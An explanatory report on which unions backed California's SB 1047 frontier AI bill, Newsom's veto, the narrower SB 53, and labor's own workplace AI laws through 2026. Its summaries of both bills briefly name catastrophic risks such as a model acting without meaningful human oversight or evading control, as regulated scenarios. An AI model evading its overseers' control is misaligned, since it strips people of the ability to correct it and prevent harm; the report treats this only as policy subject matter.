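# Organized labor and California's SB 1047 frontier AI bill

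## What was SB 1047, and why did Governor Newsom veto it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It addressed catastrophic risk, the danger that such a model contributes to mass deaths or very large damage, for example through a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The legislature passed it in late August with support from several labor unions, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

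In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or campaigns for it as its own. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. None of them is a union, so labor supported the bill as an ally in other groups' campaign, and the bill's contents reflect that.

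### What the final bill required

The bill went through ten amended versions, the last dated August 22, 2024. Accounts from the spring are therefore unreliable guides to the text that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). For example, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzed the March version.

The bill covered AI models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and required computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) became responsible for a covered model of its own if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Otherwise, the modified copy counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks. This mattered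 most to companies that publish their models for anyone to download and alter. Starting in 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

The harms in question were narrow and very large. A "critical harm" meant one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
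- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not cover job loss, workplace surveillance or the copying of performers' voices.

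Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that others had already downloaded. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets or public safety, and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

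Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It required a senior officer to sign a compliance statement every year and gave the company 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Starting January 1, 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

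The bill let the Attorney General sue for damages, punitive damages and court orders. Where a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could add a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, these maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, had complained in April that penalties under an earlier version could reach "many millions." A company was liable only if it breached the bill's duties, and the main duty was to take reasonable care. To judge whether it had done so, a court could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

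### Where workers and unions appeared in the text

Two parts of the bill dealt directly with labor. The first protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state employment law, and could not retaliate against those who did. Employees needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Those who reported such a risk were protected even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

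These rules protected people working at AI companies and their contractors, but not the workers whom workplace AI bills usually address, such as nurses, warehouse workers or actors whose employers adopt AI.

The other part was CalCompute, a proposed public cloud-computing cluster for researchers and startups, to be housed at the University of California if possible. A 14-member consortium would have planned it, with members drawn from groups that included "representatives of impacted workforce labor organizations." The consortium would also have had to recommend how CalCompute could give priority to the existing public-sector workforce. These provisions would have taken effect only if a later budget funded them.

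The bill guaranteed labor a voice in planning a computing cluster, which had no funding, but not in setting the rules for frontier models. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve new thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. The bill reserved seven of its seats for a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, two academics, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The Senate Rules Committee could choose anyone for the other two.

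### Passage and opposition

The bill met almost no resistance in the Senate in the spring. The legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows that votes against it accumulated over the summer.

| Stage | Date (2024) | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee | April 2 | 9–0 |
| Senate Governmental Organization Committee | April 23 | 11–0 |
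| Senate Appropriations Committee | May 16 | 5–0 |
| Senate floor | May 21 | 32–1 |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | June 18 | 8–0 |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee | July 2 | 9–1 |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee | August 15 | 11–3 |
| Assembly floor | August 28 | 48–16 |
| Senate, agreeing to Assembly amendments | August 29 | 30–9 |

The official roll call of the Assembly vote, in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. The vote only partly followed party lines, as seven of the 16 noes were Democrats and two Republicans voted for the bill. Secondary sources disagree about the count. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, for instance, gave it as 41–9, possibly from a count taken before all members had recorded their votes.

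The technology industry was also divided. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it might hamper innovation, while the AI company Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Venture capital investors opposed it too, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, whose district is in San Francisco. Engadget reported that several organizations, including the Chamber of Commerce, urged Newsom to veto it.

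### The veto message

The bill reached Newsom's desk on September 9, and he vetoed it twenty days later. In a three-page letter, he objected to the bill's design but accepted most of its purpose (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*).

Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by size. He wrote in his veto letter that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He argued that the bill would therefore apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He added that regulation should be based on evidence about where AI capabilities are heading and should not needlessly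 curtail innovation.

Newsom was right that the bill's final text left out small models that could be dangerous. The state could have changed the computing threshold each year, but the $100 million cost floor was fixed in statute, so regulators could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less. The floor was there to spare startups and universities, however, and covering smaller models would have meant regulating more companies, which is in tension with a concern for innovation.

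Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored how a model is used is weaker. Whether a chatbot drafts emails or screens loan applicants has little bearing on whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. That danger depends more on the model's abilities, which the bill roughly estimated from the size of the training run. Newsom's criterion suits the real problems of discrimination, privacy and errors in automated decisions. These are closer to what most unions work on, but SB 1047 was not written to address them.

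Newsom agreed with Wiener on the need for action. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," he wrote, adding that safety protocols must be adopted and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He also rejected the argument that states should leave the matter to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days, and he listed workforce disruption among the current risks that the year's AI bills addressed.

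Wiener responded on X the same day, calling the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a post reproduced in The Verge's report on the veto (2024). Wiener wrote that it left companies trying to build extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" while Congress was paralyzed. Newsom had compared SB 1047 with a better law that nobody had yet written, but Wiener objected that the actual alternative in September 2024 was no law at all. The sponsors' joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), also called the decision a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

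The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but did not. The Senate had reached that margin when it voted on August 29, but the Assembly's 48 votes were short of the 54 needed.

### Did technology donors decide the matter?

Supporters of the bill have said more bluntly that technology donors close to Newsom prevailed. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Some of the richest companies in the state wanted the veto, and Newsom begins his case in the veto letter by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The reasons he gave also fit the bill imperfectly, which raises the suspicion that they were not his real ones.

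Each of these facts also has an innocent explanation. Newsom may have weighed the interests of a major state industry without a donor asking him to, and he could sincerely hold a debatable view of regulation. The industry was also divided, and he endorsed state regulation of catastrophic risk in writing, which he had no need to do if he simply wanted to please the bill's opponents. Companies' public opposition shows that they had a motive to press Newsom, but not that private pressure changed his decision. Without testimony or documents from the governor's office, that claim remains a plausible suspicion.

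Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to draft a framework for regulating such models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records. The veto letter does not mention the group, but Wiener's office described it as part of the veto in a statement quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. The group's leaders included the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Appointing experts is consistent with both explanations of the veto, that Newsom thought the evidence too thin and that he wanted to put off a fight with the industry. The group delivered its final report in June 2025, in time for Wiener to draw on it for SB 53, the narrower successor that became law that year.

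## Which unions and worker groups backed SB 1047, and what reasons did they give?

Records show that three unions supported SB 1047: the California district council of the Iron Workers, the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), and SAG-AFTRA, which represents screen actors and other performers. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors named two more, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state body of the AFL-CIO. Of the five, only SAG-AFTRA's reasons are on record. About 120 current and former employees of AI companies also supported the bill as individuals, not through a union.

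| Union | On record by (2024) | Form of support | Reasons on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers, California district council | April 2 | Registered support | None |
| SEIU California | June 18 | Registered support | None |
| SAG-AFTRA | September 10 | Call to members, letter to Newsom | Deepfakes, stolen likenesses, cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| UFCW | September 29 | Named in the sponsors' release | None |
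| California Federation of Labor Unions | September 29 | Named in the sponsors' release | None |

### The Iron Workers and SEIU

For the April 2 hearing on SB 1047, Senate Judiciary Committee staff listed 41 supporters, based on positions that organizations had filed with the committee. The only union on the list was the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity, although staff wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill. Most of the other supporters listed were AI safety groups, startups and investors.

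SEIU California was not on that list, but it had registered its support by June 18, when the Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill. The Assembly's analysis for that hearing omits the Iron Workers, more likely because of a gap in the paperwork than a withdrawal. It also omits four other April supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and all five were listed again two weeks later. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's July 2 analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), lists both unions among nearly 50 supporters, along with TechEquity Collaborative, a nonprofit that works on the technology industry's effects on workers and renters. No union appears among the opponents on any of the three lists.

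Both positions came from California bodies rather than the national unions, so national membership figures overstate the size of the coalition. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* counted the "nearly 2-million-strong SEIU" among the bill's supporters, but that figure is the union's whole membership, most of it outside California.

The two unions' reasons for backing the bill are unknown. In the June and July analyses, committee staff quoted the sponsors, the Latino Community Foundation, and a coalition of AI labs and startups, but no union by name. Staff also quoted a joint letter from "numerous advocacy groups and scholarly groups" without listing the signatories, who may have included a union. The quoted passage concerns public safety and national security, not employment.

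Unions may also have backed the bill for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The Latino Community Foundation praised CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, and warned that a few corporations were gaining control of AI. Unions could have agreed, especially as the final bill gave labor organizations a place in the consortium that would plan the cluster. But the consortium was added only in August. In the March version, hired consultants would have done the planning, and the committee's summary mentions no labor group among them. Both unions had registered before that change, so the promised seat is unlikely to have first attracted them.

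### SAG-AFTRA's letter

SAG-AFTRA was not on any of the three committee lists. It began its public campaign on September 10, when the bill was already on Newsom's desk, by using X to ask its 160,000 members to support the bill. The next day, The Verge published the union's letter to the governor, along with letters from the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women.

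The union wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses," citing nonconsensual deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses. It said SB 1047 would make developers test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to protect "our members and the public," and called the bill "a measured first step."

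The performers' experience is only loosely connected to the bill. SB 1047 would have done nothing about deepfake pornography or copied voices, and a stolen likeness does not show that an AI model could help someone build a weapon. But the performers' experience does support the more general claim that AI companies release products before dealing with foreseeable harms, and that lawmakers therefore have to set limits. Jason George, an actor on the union's national board who had helped negotiate its 2023 contract, made the point in The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*: "We're the canaries in the coal mine."

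The passages The Verge quoted from the letter, and its summary of the letter, don't mention job loss, though the union had good reason to raise it. AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to settling the actors' 118-day strike in 2023. The contract that followed requires studios to get performers' informed consent for digital replicas (computer-generated copies of their voices or likenesses) and to pay for using them. The theft of likenesses, which deprives performers of income and control over their image, is the closest thing to an economic complaint in the quoted passages.

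The union was probably sensible to leave jobs out of its argument. SB 1047 did not regulate how employers use AI, so Newsom could easily have answered an argument about employment by pointing to other bills that did deal with it. The union was pursuing its members' more immediate concerns elsewhere, including in a digital replica bill that reached Newsom in the same weeks.

### The Hollywood artists' letter

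On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published their own letter asking Newsom to sign. They thanked him for approving two digital replica bills the week before, then wrote that SB 1047 was not about protecting artists but "about protecting everyone." SAG-AFTRA had described its members as already harmed by AI, but the artists' letter relied on expert warnings rather than claiming such harm themselves. They wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction" and cited the AI company employees who had endorsed the bill two weeks earlier.

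They also made a political appeal, reminding Newsom, "We voted for you." Several had supported him in the 2021 recall election, and the director J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, The Verge reported.

The letter came from individuals rather than a union. One of the signers wrote it, according to a person in contact with the group, and the signers included producers such as Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, who hire performers. Many signers did belong to SAG-AFTRA, however, including its president, Fran Drescher; its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland; its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher; and 12 members of its national board. An officer's signature does not commit a union, and SAG-AFTRA had already backed the bill in its own letter, so the signatures are better evidence of how much its leaders cared about the bill than of any further endorsement.

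Individual members gave a range of reasons, and distrust of large technology companies was at least as common as fear of a particular catastrophe:

- Sean Astin, an actor and board member, wrote to Newsom that no other bill sought to regulate the largest language models and the computer clusters of giant technology companies.
- The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a "robot uprising" as marketing, but said that the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks and doing too little to prevent them.
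- Mark Ruffalo argued for basic guardrails before any harm occurs, in a statement quoted in Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*.
- Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that technology this powerful called for moving fast "while being careful not to break anything."

At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of the bill before the artists' letter appeared. The person in contact with the signers told The Verge that some called SB 1047 the "big one" and suspected Newsom of signing the replica bills to distract from a coming veto. Others trusted the governor to do the right thing. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that at least some performers saw the bill as more than a favor to allies.

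### Employees of AI companies

On September 9, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They warned that the strongest models could soon give more people access to biological weapons and help attackers disable critical infrastructure. They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards.

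The point about feasibility was a reply to one of the industry's main objections. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, had called the bill's requirements vague and impractical, "if not technically infeasible." People who had built and tested frontier models were better placed than performers or ironworkers to judge whether the requirements were feasible, and some of them were contradicting their own employers.

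These employees were not elected representatives of their colleagues, and they made up a tiny share of the staff at the companies involved. The signers included senior figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had left Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI; and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI.

AI workers had the most direct stake in the bill as employees, because its whistleblower protections covered people who work on AI models. They also seem to have influenced the wording of those protections. On June 4, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter on the dangers of the technology. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were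 not yet regulated.

Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee quoted this letter at length in the July analysis published by CalMatters. They noted that the bill then protected only employees who reported violations of its rules, and proposed amendments to protect employees who warned about dangerous models even if their employer had broken no law. The final bill included this wider protection. No comparable document links a union to a change in the bill's text.

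### UFCW and the labor federation

The evidence that UFCW and the California Federation of Labor Unions backed the bill is a single sentence in a veto-day release from its three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The sponsors described a "broad bipartisan coalition" and listed its unions as SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, UFCW, the Iron Workers and the federation. Committee lists or news reports also name SEIU, SAG-AFTRA and the Iron Workers as supporters. UFCW and the federation are not on the lists from April, June or July, and The Verge did not mention them when it named the bill's union supporters in September.

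UFCW and the federation may both have joined the coalition after July. They probably agreed with the bill, since the sponsors were in a position to know who supported it and the federation could easily have exposed a false claim. But the sponsors also counted the California legislature and "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, so a group could be listed without having taken any action. There is no record of when either organization decided to support the bill or whether it told Newsom.

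### How much effort did the unions make?

The Iron Workers and SEIU California registered support for the bill, which is evidence that they agreed with it but not that they campaigned for it. Registering a position takes little work. Between the hearings of June 18 and July 2, the number of registered opponents rose from 19 to more than 150. Most of the new opponents were small startups, and Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, wrote to the committee on behalf of dozens of them. Either union may have done more than register, since committee analyses do not record who met with legislators or came to testify.

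SAG-AFTRA made the most visible effort. Besides its letter and its call to members, its leaders were willing to campaign in public. On the day of the veto, the sponsors offered reporters interviews with Joely Fisher and three members of the union's national board, but nobody from another union. The Verge reported that SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside its own industry that SAG-AFTRA had backed. The union's 2024 legislation tracker listed 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly on entertainment matters such as replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

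The legislature had already passed the bill by then, so the union's campaign could influence only Newsom. The sponsors reported that more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and that more than 7,000 people signed a petition organized by Accountable Tech, an advocacy group. They did not report how many were union members, so the campaign's reach is hard to measure.

In August 2024, as the legislature approached its final votes, the labor federation's agenda listed nine bills to support, and SB 1047 was not one of them. This was partly because the federation had co-sponsored all nine with other unions, while other groups had sponsored SB 1047. But the federation also used the agenda to urge legislators to oppose a bill delaying earthquake-safety requirements for hospitals, so it did include other groups' bills when it considered them important enough.

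Four of the nine bills dealt with technology at work:

| Bill | Union co-sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 | SAG-AFTRA | Require that a union or lawyer represent workers before they agree to a contract allowing use of their digital likeness |
| SB 1220 | SEIU | Ban the use of AI to replace workers at call centers for public benefits, such as the health program Medi-Cal and the food program CalFresh |
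| AB 2286 | Teamsters and SMART, two transportation unions | Require a human safety operator on driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds |
| SB 1446 | UFCW | Set safe staffing levels in grocery and drug stores, and require notice before employers bring in technology that eliminates, automates or monitors core tasks |

SAG-AFTRA, SEIU and UFCW each co-sponsored a technology bill for their own members while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature. SEIU's call center bill and UFCW's retail bill directly addressed job losses, which SB 1047 did not cover.

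## What did unions gain from SB 53 and from their own AI bills?

SB 53 gave unions little. Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It reserves three seats for labor on a temporary planning body and gives whistleblower rights to some employees of AI companies. The AI bills that unions sponsored did more for their members. Newsom signed two for performers in 2024, vetoed one on automated management in 2025, and signed at least eight others in September 2026.

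### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition does not cover job losses, which SB 1047 also left out.

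A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

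Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law's fines apply only to large ones.

SB 53 requires companies to explain their safety practices but sets no standard for those practices. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. A company that commits in its framework to holding back a dangerous model must keep that commitment, but it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

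The penalties are also much smaller than SB 1047's. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, as Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* while the bill awaited Newsom's decision.

Some of these cuts came late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists changes that Wiener had accepted to meet opponents' concerns. The changes removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Committee staff called the result "a very light-touch approach." The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 the day after the hearing.

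### Which unions supported it?

The committee's analysis lists the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the California district council of the Iron Workers as the three labor organizations in support. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), from two days earlier, lists the same three. No union sponsored the bill. Its sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group.

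The federation made a firmer commitment than in 2024, because this time it registered a position. Its representative and one from the Iron Workers also signed an August 7 coalition letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which Encode (2025) published.

That letter gives both organizations' reasons for supporting the bill, but none is specific to labor. The signers argued that the benefits of "avoiding catastrophic harm" far outweighed the bill's cost, and that the bill followed the recommendations of the expert group Newsom had convened after the veto. They praised CalCompute as a resource for academics and startups, but did not mention jobs or labor's seats on the consortium that would plan CalCompute. The three sponsors signed first, followed by more than 30 other groups, so the letter probably reflects what a broad coalition could agree on rather than what the two labor organizations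 cared about most.

The letter also supported the July version of the bill, which still included audits. Committee staff warned in September that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so the lists do not show that unions accepted the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules, the change that most directly affected workers.

SAG-AFTRA and UFCW are on neither list. This is weak evidence about their views, since SAG-AFTRA was also missing from the committee lists for SB 1047 and later campaigned for that bill. SAG-AFTRA also belongs to the national AFL-CIO and may have been content to let the state federation speak for labor. But there is no sign that SAG-AFTRA campaigned for SB 53 as it had for SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener's release quoted researchers, startup founders and nonprofit leaders, but no union. The signing announcement, the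 Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), quoted no union either.

SAG-AFTRA pursued bills closer to its members' work. In March 2025, it helped launch AB 412, a bill it co-sponsored on disclosing the copyrighted material used to train AI models (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In October, it thanked Newsom for signing SB 683, which protects performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

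### What does SB 53 give labor?

Labor's clearest gain is three of the 14 seats on the consortium that is to plan CalCompute. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints labor representatives to those seats. SB 1047 would also have given labor a place, but without a fixed number of seats, according to the copy of the bill published by CalMatters.

The three seats carry little power. The consortium writes a report for the legislature, due by January 1, 2027, and then dissolves. Its members are unpaid and have no say over the safety rules for frontier models. The state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. It must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government, but the law does not list labor.

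SB 53 also keeps SB 1047's clause on giving priority to the existing public-sector workforce, which could matter to SEIU because it represents many government employees. In the meantime, the Government Operations Agency, which houses the consortium, expected to use contract workers for the planning because the deadline was short, according to the Senate analysis. It put the total cost at $2.5 million.

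None of this takes effect until the legislature provides money. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, wrote that nobody had been appointed and that it was still looking for nominees. On December 1, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported that a "CalComputer Consortium" was preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs. That resembles the work the law describes, but it is unclear whether this is the official body or whether union representatives sit on it. If it is the official body, the union seats will disappear once it delivers its report.

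The whistleblower rights are more substantial, but few workers have them. SB 53 added them to the Labor Code, starting at section 1107, for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." A frontier developer may not stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting it, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. An employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

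SB 1047's whistleblower protections were broader than SB 53's and would have covered any employee of a covered developer and some contractors. Under SB 53, an older law still protects an engineer without safety duties who reports that the company has violated the act, but the engineer gets no new protection for warning about a danger that is legal. The Assembly committee noted that contractors lost their protection, including outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave. Auditors and red-teamers are often in a good position to notice a dangerous model.

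Like its predecessor, SB 53 has no provisions on collective bargaining, layoffs or the use of AI by other employers.

### The unions' own bills in 2024 and 2025

Newsom gave SAG-AFTRA much more on digital replicas. In September 2024 he went to the union's Los Angeles headquarters to sign two bills it had sponsored. AB 2602 requires that living performers be represented by a lawyer or union and that their contracts describe how a replica will be used. AB 1836 requires the consent of a dead performer's estate and, according to SAG-AFTRA, removes exemptions for film and television. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed AB 1836 11–0 after Jodi Long, SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles president, testified for it.

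The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, had played an important part in securing approval by reaching out to the governor's office. This is the most direct account of labor influencing Newsom on an AI bill, though a union has reason to credit its own officers. Fisher also spoke up for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed later the same month. Access to the governor may have helped with a bill on performers' contracts, but it was not enough to win approval for SB 1047, which would have regulated some of the state's largest companies.

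Sponsorship did not guarantee a signature either. Newsom also vetoed AB 2286, the Teamsters' bill on driverless trucks, that September.

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, an early attempt to stop employers from letting software decide whom to discipline or fire. He signed SB 53, which regulated AI developers, after the same legislative session. Unions had supported SB 53, but SB 7 was one of their own priorities. SB 7 would also have affected far more businesses, since many companies manage workers with software but only a handful train frontier models.

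### The workplace laws of 2026

Unions returned in 2026 with a larger package of bills. At a news conference near the Capitol, national labor leaders warned that failing to protect workers from AI could hurt Newsom's presidential ambitions, according to the California Senate's *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial*. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said he could not avoid questions about AI and "Big Tech billionaires" by waiting out his term.

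On September 30, his last day to act on bills before leaving office in January, Newsom signed five AI bills that unions had sponsored. He had signed at least three others earlier that month. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) described them as follows:

| Bill | Union sponsors | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Labor federation, Teamsters | Bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data |
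| SB 951 | Labor federation | Gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring |
| AB 1331 | Labor federation, Teamsters | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1883 | Labor federation, Teamsters | Bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects their neural data |
| AB 1979 | California Nurses Association | Keeps licensed professionals, not AI, in charge of clinical decisions |
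| SB 928 | California Faculty Association | Prohibits California State University from replacing faculty with AI |
| AB 2148 | California Federation of Teachers | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people |
| AB 1609 | Communications Workers of America | Requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request |

Several of these laws place direct limits on employers. SB 947 gives unions much of what they sought in SB 7, which the federation describes as an earlier version of the same bill. Others do less than their subjects suggest. SB 951 does not prevent layoffs, and AB 1331 does not cover the rest of the workplace. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, called the package a real victory for labor but noted that some bills were narrow and others had been scaled down to get them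 passed.

Newsom also vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, and another that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. Both would have given workers or unions more power in disputes over how an employer adopts AI. Most of the bills he signed instead set fixed rules for employers. Two vetoes are too few to establish a pattern, but they left unions with more protection from AI than control over its introduction. CalMatters reached a similar conclusion in its headline, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026), while some of the decisions were still pending.

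Newsom also signed two bills that September to encourage more monitoring of AI models, CalMatters reported. It is unclear whether unions took a position on them. When Gonzalez and Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, celebrated the session's results, they focused on surveillance, human control and jobs.

SAG-AFTRA's main public statement on national AI policy that year also concerned its members' work. In March it strongly supported President Trump's AI policy framework, citing the framework's call for a federal law on digital replicas, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. Judging by its public positions, the union did not regularly campaign on catastrophic risk after SB 1047.

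### Do these outcomes show labor's influence?

Unions campaigned more visibly for SB 1047, which failed, than for SB 53, which became law, so union effort cannot have been the main difference between the two frontier-model bills. More obvious differences are that SB 53 required much less of companies and followed the advice of experts Newsom had chosen.

The industry's position had also softened. Anthropic, which had been cautious about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates." KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step." Labor's support may still have helped Wiener assemble a majority, but the votes of 37–0 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly suggest that he had more votes than he needed.

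The unions' own bills are better evidence of influence, particularly over what the legislature considers. It is hard to see who else would have pushed for a law reserving public school jobs for humans. Unions also got these bills through the legislature against what Shuler called "a massive corporate lobbying campaign." But only some bills reach the governor, and unions may have dropped their more ambitious demands along the way, so the number signed overstates how much of their agenda they achieved.

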